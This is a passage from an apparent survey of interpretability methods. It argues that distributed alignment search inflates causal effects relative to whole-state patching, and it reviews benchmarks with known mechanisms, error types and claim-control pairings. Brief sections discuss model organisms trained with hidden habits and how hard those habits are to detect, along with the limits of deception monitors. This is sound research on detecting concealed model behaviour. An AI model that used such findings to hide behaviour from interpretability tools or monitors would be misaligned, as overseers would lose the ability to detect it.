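largest effect / effect of whole-state patching = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees, as in the example, and 3.38 at 80 degrees. Patching along either the average change or w gives exactly the whole-state effect. Only a mixture of the two directions gives a larger effect, and the effect is largest halfway between them.

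### What each loss rewards

Geiger and colleagues designed DAS to find swaps whose effects match the algorithm's, but cross-entropy training optimizes for something slightly different. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 90% on the source sentence. A patch that reproduces this probability exactly has a loss of −log 0.90, or 0.11. A patch that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01, so training pushes toward the second patch, even though the unpatched network never gives "are" such a high probability.

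Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective *effect-seeking* if it keeps improving as the effect grows. A *target-aimed* objective, such as the squared error between the patch's effect and T, is best when the effect equals a particular value. Researchers fit probes and differences of means using only the states and labels, not the intervention's effect.

A method called CDAS, from Bao and colleagues (2026), uses the same swap as DAS but a different loss. They argued that maximising the probability of an answer makes interventions prone to overfitting, so they compare the patched model's whole next-word distribution, P, with the distribution Q from the source run. Their loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

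JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R), where R = ½(P + Q)

which is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. If the model is choosing between only two words, raising "are" from 90% to 99% increases this loss from 0 to 0.02, while cross-entropy falls.

### Just before the output

The clearest place to test this is the model's last state at the last word, since everything that affects the answer passes through it. Copying this state from the source run makes the output identical to that run's, so whole-state patching gives exactly T. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS there in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. For each task, they started from the same random directions and changed only the loss.

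After excluding cases with too little data or no clear total effect, 1,168 combinations of task and model remained. In 1,124 of these, a separate search found a direction whose effect clearly exceeded T. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of them. When DAS was trained with squared error to match T, the median distance from T was only 3.0%. The table shows medians for some of the tasks.

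| Tasks | Number of tasks | DAS with cross-entropy | Squared error's distance from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | 29 | 2.79 T | 2.4% |
| Sentiment templates | 9 | 3.35 T | 8.4% |
| Facts about cities, people and objects | 25 | 2.35 T | 3.7% |
| John and Mary task, one pair of names | 1 | 1.80 T | 0.5% |
| John and Mary task, twenty names | 1 | 0.16 T | 83.1% |
| All 90 tasks | 90 | 2.34 T | 3.0% |

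The task with twenty names is an exception. Even the best single direction falls short of T there because one direction can't encode so many different answers. When DAS could use 16 or more dimensions, it exceeded T on this task too.

CDAS also came close to T, with a median of 0.91 to 1.06 T depending on the model, but individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T.

The strongest support for the geometric explanation is that it predicts the size of the excess before any training. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the readout direction and the average change was 79.7 degrees, which gives a predicted maximum of about 3.3 T. Across the 13 models that don't cap their final logits, predictions of the largest effect from the angle had a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%. DAS also found directions close to the predicted one.

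The 28 cases in which cross-entropy did not exceed T mostly fit the theory too. In 27 of them, the base's answer was the word "ever", which the models gave a probability of about 0.5%. Cross-entropy improves very little when an already improbable word becomes less probable, so DAS didn't learn to suppress "ever", although suppressing it would have greatly increased the log odds. In the remaining case, one of three training runs lagged behind.

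Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. Within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the largest possible effect grew by a median of 24% to 41% from the smallest to the largest of the three models tested, and the effect that DAS reached grew by 16% to 29%.

### Inside the network

Elsewhere in a network, a state carries only some of the information that affects the answer, so Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure the whole-state effect, G, at each site (one part of the sentence at one layer). In six models with up to a billion parameters, the effect of DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

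In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and states from a negative review were patched in to push the answer from "great" to "terrible". Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while copying only the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T.

Much of this extra effect comes from changing the model's attention. An attention head gives each earlier word a score, and the scores determine each word's share of the head's attention. If a word receives 1% of the attention, raising its score by 4.6 increases its share to about 50%, because e^4.6 is roughly 100. A patch along a mixture of the natural difference between two reviews and the direction the head uses to compute the score can raise that score, even though the natural difference alone may not affect it. The geometry is the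 same as before.

To measure this route, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their base-run values. At "cherished", the effect of DAS fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Over all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of DAS's excess over G, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. DAS therefore relied on changes in attention much more than the network's own signal did.

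Patching a single site might understate the network's use of a state, for example if two words matter only together. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence, measured what the site added, and took the larger of this added effect and the effect of the site alone. They still found 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect but DAS did. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was at least 0.43 T. A researcher could easily mistake the sites with larger effects for places where the model stores the variable.

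Training an intervention toward a target effect prevents inflation here only if the target is right. Interventions trained with a squared error aimed at T had effects that exceeded G by a median of 0.09 T, not much better than the 0.11 T for cross-entropy, because most sites normally produce only a small part of T. Training with a squared error aimed at G gave effects close to G, as did the difference of means, which needs no training on outputs. CDAS has the same weakness as aiming at T, because it is trained to reproduce the source run's final output whichever state it patches. At 3,720 sites, CDAS had an effect where patching the whole state had none.

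### Could the larger effect be the correct one?

The decomposition alone doesn't show that the excess is spurious. The rest of the state might move the output back because it holds a second feature that favours the base's answer. Suppose the subject's grammatical number adds 1.0 to the log odds and some other difference between the sentences subtracts 0.3. Copying the whole state gives 0.7, but a direction that isolates number gives 1.0, which is the better estimate of the effect of grammatical number.

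CausalGym's six number-agreement tasks could have this problem, because the two subjects in a pair are often different nouns, such as "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of task and model. Its medians ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 T with the original pairs. Changing the noun but not its number moved the output by 0.00 T on average. This is good evidence that the different nouns didn't inflate the effect, although the new pairs can't separate number from other features of plural nouns, and the other tasks had no such control.

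Training with the squared error finds a direction whose effect is close to T. This shows that the loss controls the size of the effect, but not that T is the correct size. By the same theory, a loss aimed at half of T should usually find a direction with half the effect. The reason to use T as the reference is that copying the entire state transfers every relevant difference between the runs, including any that cancel, and creates no combination that the source run didn't produce at that site.

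Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on new sentence templates for the task with two names, it exceeded T in all 13 models with usable data. It also exceeded T in 223 of 224 eligible cases on new prompts about facts. Held-out data can expose a direction that works only for particular names or cities, but a direction that exaggerates the effect by the same amount for every input will pass. The effect did shrink on tests less similar to the training data. On different grammatical constructions, the median for DAS fell to 0.45 T, mainly because even the best direction often no longer exceeded T.

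DAS still exceeded T in 1,102 of the 1,124 cases after ten passes through the data instead of one, so too little training does not explain the excess.

### The published scores again

On CausalGym, DAS beat whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740. If DAS were better at finding where a variable is, whole-state patching should also have a large effect at the places DAS chose. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and found that, in each layer, whole-state patching did about as well at the best place for DAS as at its own best place. DAS's lead therefore came almost entirely from larger effects, not from finding better places.

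They also found that the benchmark's released code mistakenly swaps the word positions of the base and source sentences, which can make an intervention read the wrong word on 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected the code and reran those tasks on five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and linear probes reached 96–100%. DAS remained at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. After the correction, the simple supervised methods have nearly the same effect as copying the whole state, and they look much better than they did in the original ranking.

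Whole-state patching supports part of what Arora and colleagues read from their DAS maps. In Pythia-1b, they traced the information that a sentence starts with "No" as it moved to "that", then to the auxiliary verb, then to the main verb, and whole-state patching had its largest effects along the same path. But DAS also had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the word "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching had at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of this DAS effect.

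The sentiment direction that scored 109.8% is a poor example of inflation. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code and got 114.7%, but the 95% band, which allows for choosing the best of 24 layers, ran from 85.0% to 137.4%. The test had only 22 to 28 prompts per model. The code also trains the direction at the adjective alone but scores it at every position, so the direction was never trained for the intervention that produced the published score. Of the seven models they tried, only Pythia-410m gave a much higher score, 198.8%. Its band included 100% only because of a small-sample correction that they chose after seeing the first result for that model.

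Interchange intervention accuracy can hide an inflated effect. If DAS and whole-state patching both change every answer, both score 100%, however far each moves the odds. Both scored 100% in 317 of the 1,103 cases in which DAS exceeded T at the last state. Inside the networks, accuracy did reveal about half of the inflated effects.

CausalGym's selectivity scores correct for some of the inflation. On these scores, DAS outperformed whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest models. But a control task only tests whether a method can produce arbitrary answers, so it doesn't measure how much of the right answer the network would have produced from a given site.

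### A reference for each site

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever a researcher reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and report it with an interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
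3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned intervention with attention frozen. The steps need at most five patched runs per test pair, and they work for directions from any method. For the film review, they give these results, in multiples of T:

| Site | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention frozen |
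|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) would rank "cherished" in layer 10 above "sweet" in layer 2, but whole-state patching reverses the order. Freezing attention changes nothing at the last state, because no attention layers follow it.

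A ratio close to 1 doesn't show that a direction corresponds to the variable, because the ratio only detects effects that are too large. In the three-number network that Makelov and colleagues used as their example, the disputed direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so it would pass with a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 isn't conclusive either, because a real opposing feature could lower the whole-state effect.

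### How far the result extends

The theory assumes that the output responds almost linearly to a patch. This approximation works well at the last state of most models, where it estimated the whole-state effect with a median error of at most 3.8%. Gemma-2-9B is an exception because it limits how large its final logits can become. In 47 of its 71 tasks, at least one direction exceeded the predicted maximum, but none did after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit.

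The theory is less accurate inside the networks. Its predicted excess had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the actual excess, and DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The finding that DAS exceeds whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because it comes from comparing two measured effects.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's internal maps cover mainly small models. They also mapped four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but only on three grammar tasks. DAS exceeded whole-state patching at 1,322 of 1,352 sites in these larger models, much the same pattern as in the small ones. They tested no instruction-tuned models, and they trained only single directions inside the networks.

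Whether an inflated effect is a problem also depends on the intervention's purpose. The patched output does move further, and someone who wants a model to output "terrible" has no reason to prefer a patch that raises confidence only to the model's usual level. Tanyel and Ayvaz also accept that whole-state patching can't settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu over whether such effects are illusions.

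Even when the goal is only to control a network's behavior, it can matter whether an intervention works through the network's own mechanism. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to remove a harmful behavior might suppress it through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use and leave the original one in place. They haven't tested this, and their measurements cover only swaps between two inputs, not steering, ablation or permanent edits.

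## Which tests can tell a real mechanism from a spurious one?

Nobody knows exactly how a large language model does most of what it does, so researchers usually can't check a finding against the true mechanism. Some have therefore built networks whose mechanism they know in advance. If a method's results on such a network contradict the known mechanism, the method is wrong.

### Networks compiled from programs

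Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream, and each step becomes an attention layer or an MLP. One program, which Miller and colleagues also used to compare ablations, computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". The compiled network's state at each position has 14 numbers, of which 12 describe the input, one records whether the current character is "x", and one holds the answer.

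Lindner and colleagues propose using such networks to test probes but don't report doing so. For this network, the result can be inferred from the input, which already marks each character separately. A linear probe for "x" would be 100% accurate before the MLP that computes that variable has run. A probe for "a" would also be 100% accurate at every layer, although the program doesn't use that information. Probe accuracy therefore wouldn't show where the network computes a variable or which variables matter. Patching did better in Miller and colleagues' test, once the search and the answer key used the same ablation.

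Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and a researcher can often read a variable from a single coordinate. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a linear map that compresses the state into fewer dimensions. The network that counts "x" needed only six. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity, where the original used a separate coordinate for each position. So even though this limited training penalised differences from the original's layer outputs, the original mechanism no longer reliably described the compressed network. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

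### Networks trained to follow an algorithm

*Interchange intervention training* is the reverse of DAS. It fixes the alignment and trains the network's weights until swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) found that this doesn't guarantee that the network uses the intended mechanism.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be 100% even when the algorithm omits units that affect the network's output. Suppose an algorithm stores v = 3x and outputs v + 2, while a network has three units, n1 = 3x, n2 = x and n3 = −x, and outputs n1 + n2 + n3 + 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, replacing v with its source value makes the algorithm output 14, and doing the same to n1 makes the network output 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14. The outputs match for every other pair of inputs too, so IIA is 100%. But replacing n2 with its source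 value changes the network's output from 5 to 8, and nothing in the algorithm corresponds to n2.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for any change in output caused by swapping a component outside the circuit. They built 86 small transformers this way, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the task with John and Mary. In networks trained without the penalty, components outside the supposed circuit often affected the output even when IIA was 100%. The alignment was fixed in advance, so a perfect IIA can mislead even without a learned alignment map.

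The penalty still allows a component to contribute a constant. This may be why Gupta and colleagues found an effect when they set components outside the circuit to zero, but not when they replaced each one with its average.

Gupta and colleagues then compared several circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those that hardly matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference. However, the strict training left the test networks with very small gradients, which may have handicapped methods that rely on them, so part of the ranking may come from the training. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because EAP-IG also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC.

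InterpBench doesn't test DAS, because its circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs rather than subspaces. The closest test is by Sutter and colleagues, who could distinguish two networks with known algorithms when they used rotations, but not when they used flexible maps.

### Shared benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a public benchmark that mostly uses ordinary language models. Its first part scores circuit-finding methods. To avoid depending on one circuit size, it measures faithfulness f(k) for circuits that keep a share k of the connections, and computes

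distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

which is zero if the circuit behaves like the full model at every size. Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known circuit for the task with two names, where they could check the connections directly.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
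| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP (a fast estimate of patching) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Patching connections one at a time was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections separately may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Reversing the method's ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.72, so the failure looks more like a systematic fault than noise. Evidence from one known network is not conclusive, but a circuit can reproduce a model's behavior without containing the right connections, and on GPT-2 researchers can check only the behavior.

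The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a variable and separate it from others. Suppose the right option in the base question is the fourth, labelled D, and in the source question it is the second, labelled R. Copying the *position* of the answer from the source to the base should make the model output B, the base's second label, while copying the *answer itself* should make it output R. A method that copies everything can't pass both tests in the same layer. The table shows average IIA across layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

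| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE units | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carried digit in addition, Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

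DAS usually scores highest, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because it is the only method here that builds its features from the algorithm's predictions. The results for the carried digit are hard to interpret because the models may not carry digits at all, or may store the carry in a non-linear form. When the true mechanism is unknown, a low score could result from either a bad method or a wrong hypothesis.

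A high score can be ambiguous too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama, average IIA rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 83% for its continent. Arad and colleagues repeat the warning about flexible maps from Sutter and colleagues and ask for more controls. This may be less of a concern here, because the non-linear functions were active only during training and a much simpler version scored almost the same.

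Knowing a task's rules does not reveal the mechanism a network uses to solve it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers on short logic proofs with fixed rules. Two networks' circuits seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. If all 128 heads in a layer tied, a rule that picked the ten lowest-numbered heads would pick the same ten in both networks, while two random picks of ten would share fewer than one head on average. Sheng and Fu's ablations were more informative than these overlap counts. In one network, disabling the components that appeared only in the circuit for combined proofs lowered accuracy on those proofs and largely spared the simple ones.

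### From built networks to natural ones

The best evidence on whether success carries over comes from *model organisms*, language models that researchers train to have a hidden habit so that others can test whether their tools find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters to have one of three habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each habit in up to seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the habit about equally often.

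Szablewski and colleagues' tools still found the habit much more easily in some versions of the model than in others. Versions with the habit worked into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise, were often among the hardest. Versions that learned the habit by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. The tools included steering and a language model trained to describe internal states, but not probes, patching or DAS, so the evidence for those methods is indirect. It does suggest that success on a built network depends partly on the method used to build it.

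When researchers test a method on a simple network built to contain a known mechanism, failure is more informative than success, because the method should find the mechanism unless there is a good reason it can't. Small gradients or too few examples might be such a reason.

### Four errors and their remedies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the field's failures into four kinds of error, which need different remedies.

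| Error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A circuit changes when the data are resampled | Repeat over seeds and data, correct for multiple tests, report intervals |
| Misspecification | No candidate for the carried digit fits Gemma well | Report how badly the best candidate fits, and consider other hypotheses |
| Non-identifiability | A small XOR network has 159 perfect alignments | Restrict the explanations, ask more discriminating questions, or report all that fit |
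| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Decoding a property is taken to show that the network uses it | Measure what the claim is about, and compare with a suitable null model |

More data helps with estimation error but not with non-identifiability. The paper makes this precise by treating an explanation e as a way to predict a network's answers to questions q, such as "what happens after this swap?". Its error is

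L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures the disagreement. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, L is 1 − IIA. An explanation is identifiable if no other has an equally low error.

In the toy network that conjugates verbs, for instance, only sentences whose two nouns differ in number can separate "match the subject" from "match the nearer noun". Dropping questions from a test never helps separate explanations, because any explanation that was perfect on the full set is also perfect on the smaller one.

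The remedy for non-identifiability depends on its source. Many probes can fit the same data, so the paper recommends limiting probe complexity. In intervention studies, the network itself may contain several pathways that are each sufficient, so more targeted interventions are the better remedy.

The paper also argues that null models needn't take much compute. For example, randomly rotating a layer's states takes one forward pass or less. But a rotation doesn't change what an unrestricted linear probe can decode, so it is useful only for testing claims that individual neurons are special.

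### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to say what must be true for their evidence to support their conclusion. Economists already do this when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. Lin and Liu list these assumptions:

| Method | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit includes every relevant pathway; the patch doesn't activate dormant ones; the metric captures the behavior in question |
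| Causal abstraction | The alignment still holds under intervention; the search found a real alignment and not an artifact |
| Probing with ablation | The property is in the neurons or small subspace tested; ablation removes all of it; the change in behavior reflects that property |

Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions, how each could fail a test, and what would change if it did.

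None of the ten papers Lin and Liu read had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partly. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

A second survey of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this adds less than it seems to because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text where such a section would appear. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

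The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Reviewers could use a section listing a paper's assumptions to see which test to ask for, and an author who had to write "this patch does not activate dormant pathways" would have a reason to check. Listing an assumption doesn't make it true, though, and Lin and Liu accept that these sections could become boilerplate.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

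Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing words that fit the evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals, and argue that evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. A probe that predicts a chatbot's refusals is on the lowest rung and supports only a claim about decodability. Evidence from the higher rungs has limits too:

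| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the states changes refusal | This intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism |
| A different state would have led to refusal on one particular prompt | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, authors who had only patched a component wrote that it "encodes" something or called it "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues accept that such wording may be convention rather than error, since the result depends on how they assigned verbs to rungs.

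Researchers can test counterfactual claims about a neural network by rerunning it on the same prompt with one component disabled, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. The view that such claims are mostly out of reach therefore seems too pessimistic for neural networks. Claims about concepts such as honesty are harder to test, because the researcher must first establish which states correspond to the concept and what else to hold fixed.

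### Does the mechanism matter if the tool works?

Neel Nanda and others replied to such demands in 2025 with what they call pragmatic interpretability. Joshi and colleagues summarise it as choosing measurable tasks on which success would help with a larger goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. They cite a precedent in which concepts extracted from a chess program improved grandmasters' play.

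This reply holds for claims about prediction and control. A probe that reliably flags harmful requests is a useful monitor even if the model never uses the direction the probe detects. A steering vector that makes a model refuse is what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle", whether or not it works through the mechanism that normally produces refusal.

A monitor's usefulness doesn't show that the model itself represents refusal along that direction, and the monitor still needs to be compared against controls. A monitor that does no better than counting words isn't worth using, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model.

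Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. Developers can partly answer this by testing the tool in the setting where they will use it. That works for a spam filter, because new examples arrive every day, but much less well for a deception monitor, because the lies that matter most may be rare or unlike any in the test set. In that case, it helps to know why the monitor works.

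### Claims and controls

| Claim | Cheapest adequate control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe didn't just memorise labels | Control task with a fixed random label for each word | Whether training produced the information |
| Training produced the result | The same analysis on random networks | Whether the network uses it |
| The probe detects more than wording | Text-only baseline, plus data that break the suspected correlation | Confounds that remain in the new data |
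| The network uses the property | Concept erasure, compared with an equally large unrelated edit | Damage to correlated properties; backup copies |
| This site carries the information behind a learned effect | Whole-state patching at the same site | Which part of the state matters; effects that cancel |
| The intervention uses a normal pathway | Limit later neurons to their natural range, with a method checked on planted pathways | Unnatural combinations of normal values |
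| The network computes by this algorithm | Rival algorithms with the same simple map, new inputs and random networks | Algorithms nobody tested |
| The method can recover mechanisms | A network with a known mechanism | Whether it works on natural networks |
| The direction is a useful monitor or control | New data from the intended setting, compared with a simpler tool | Why it works and when it will fail |
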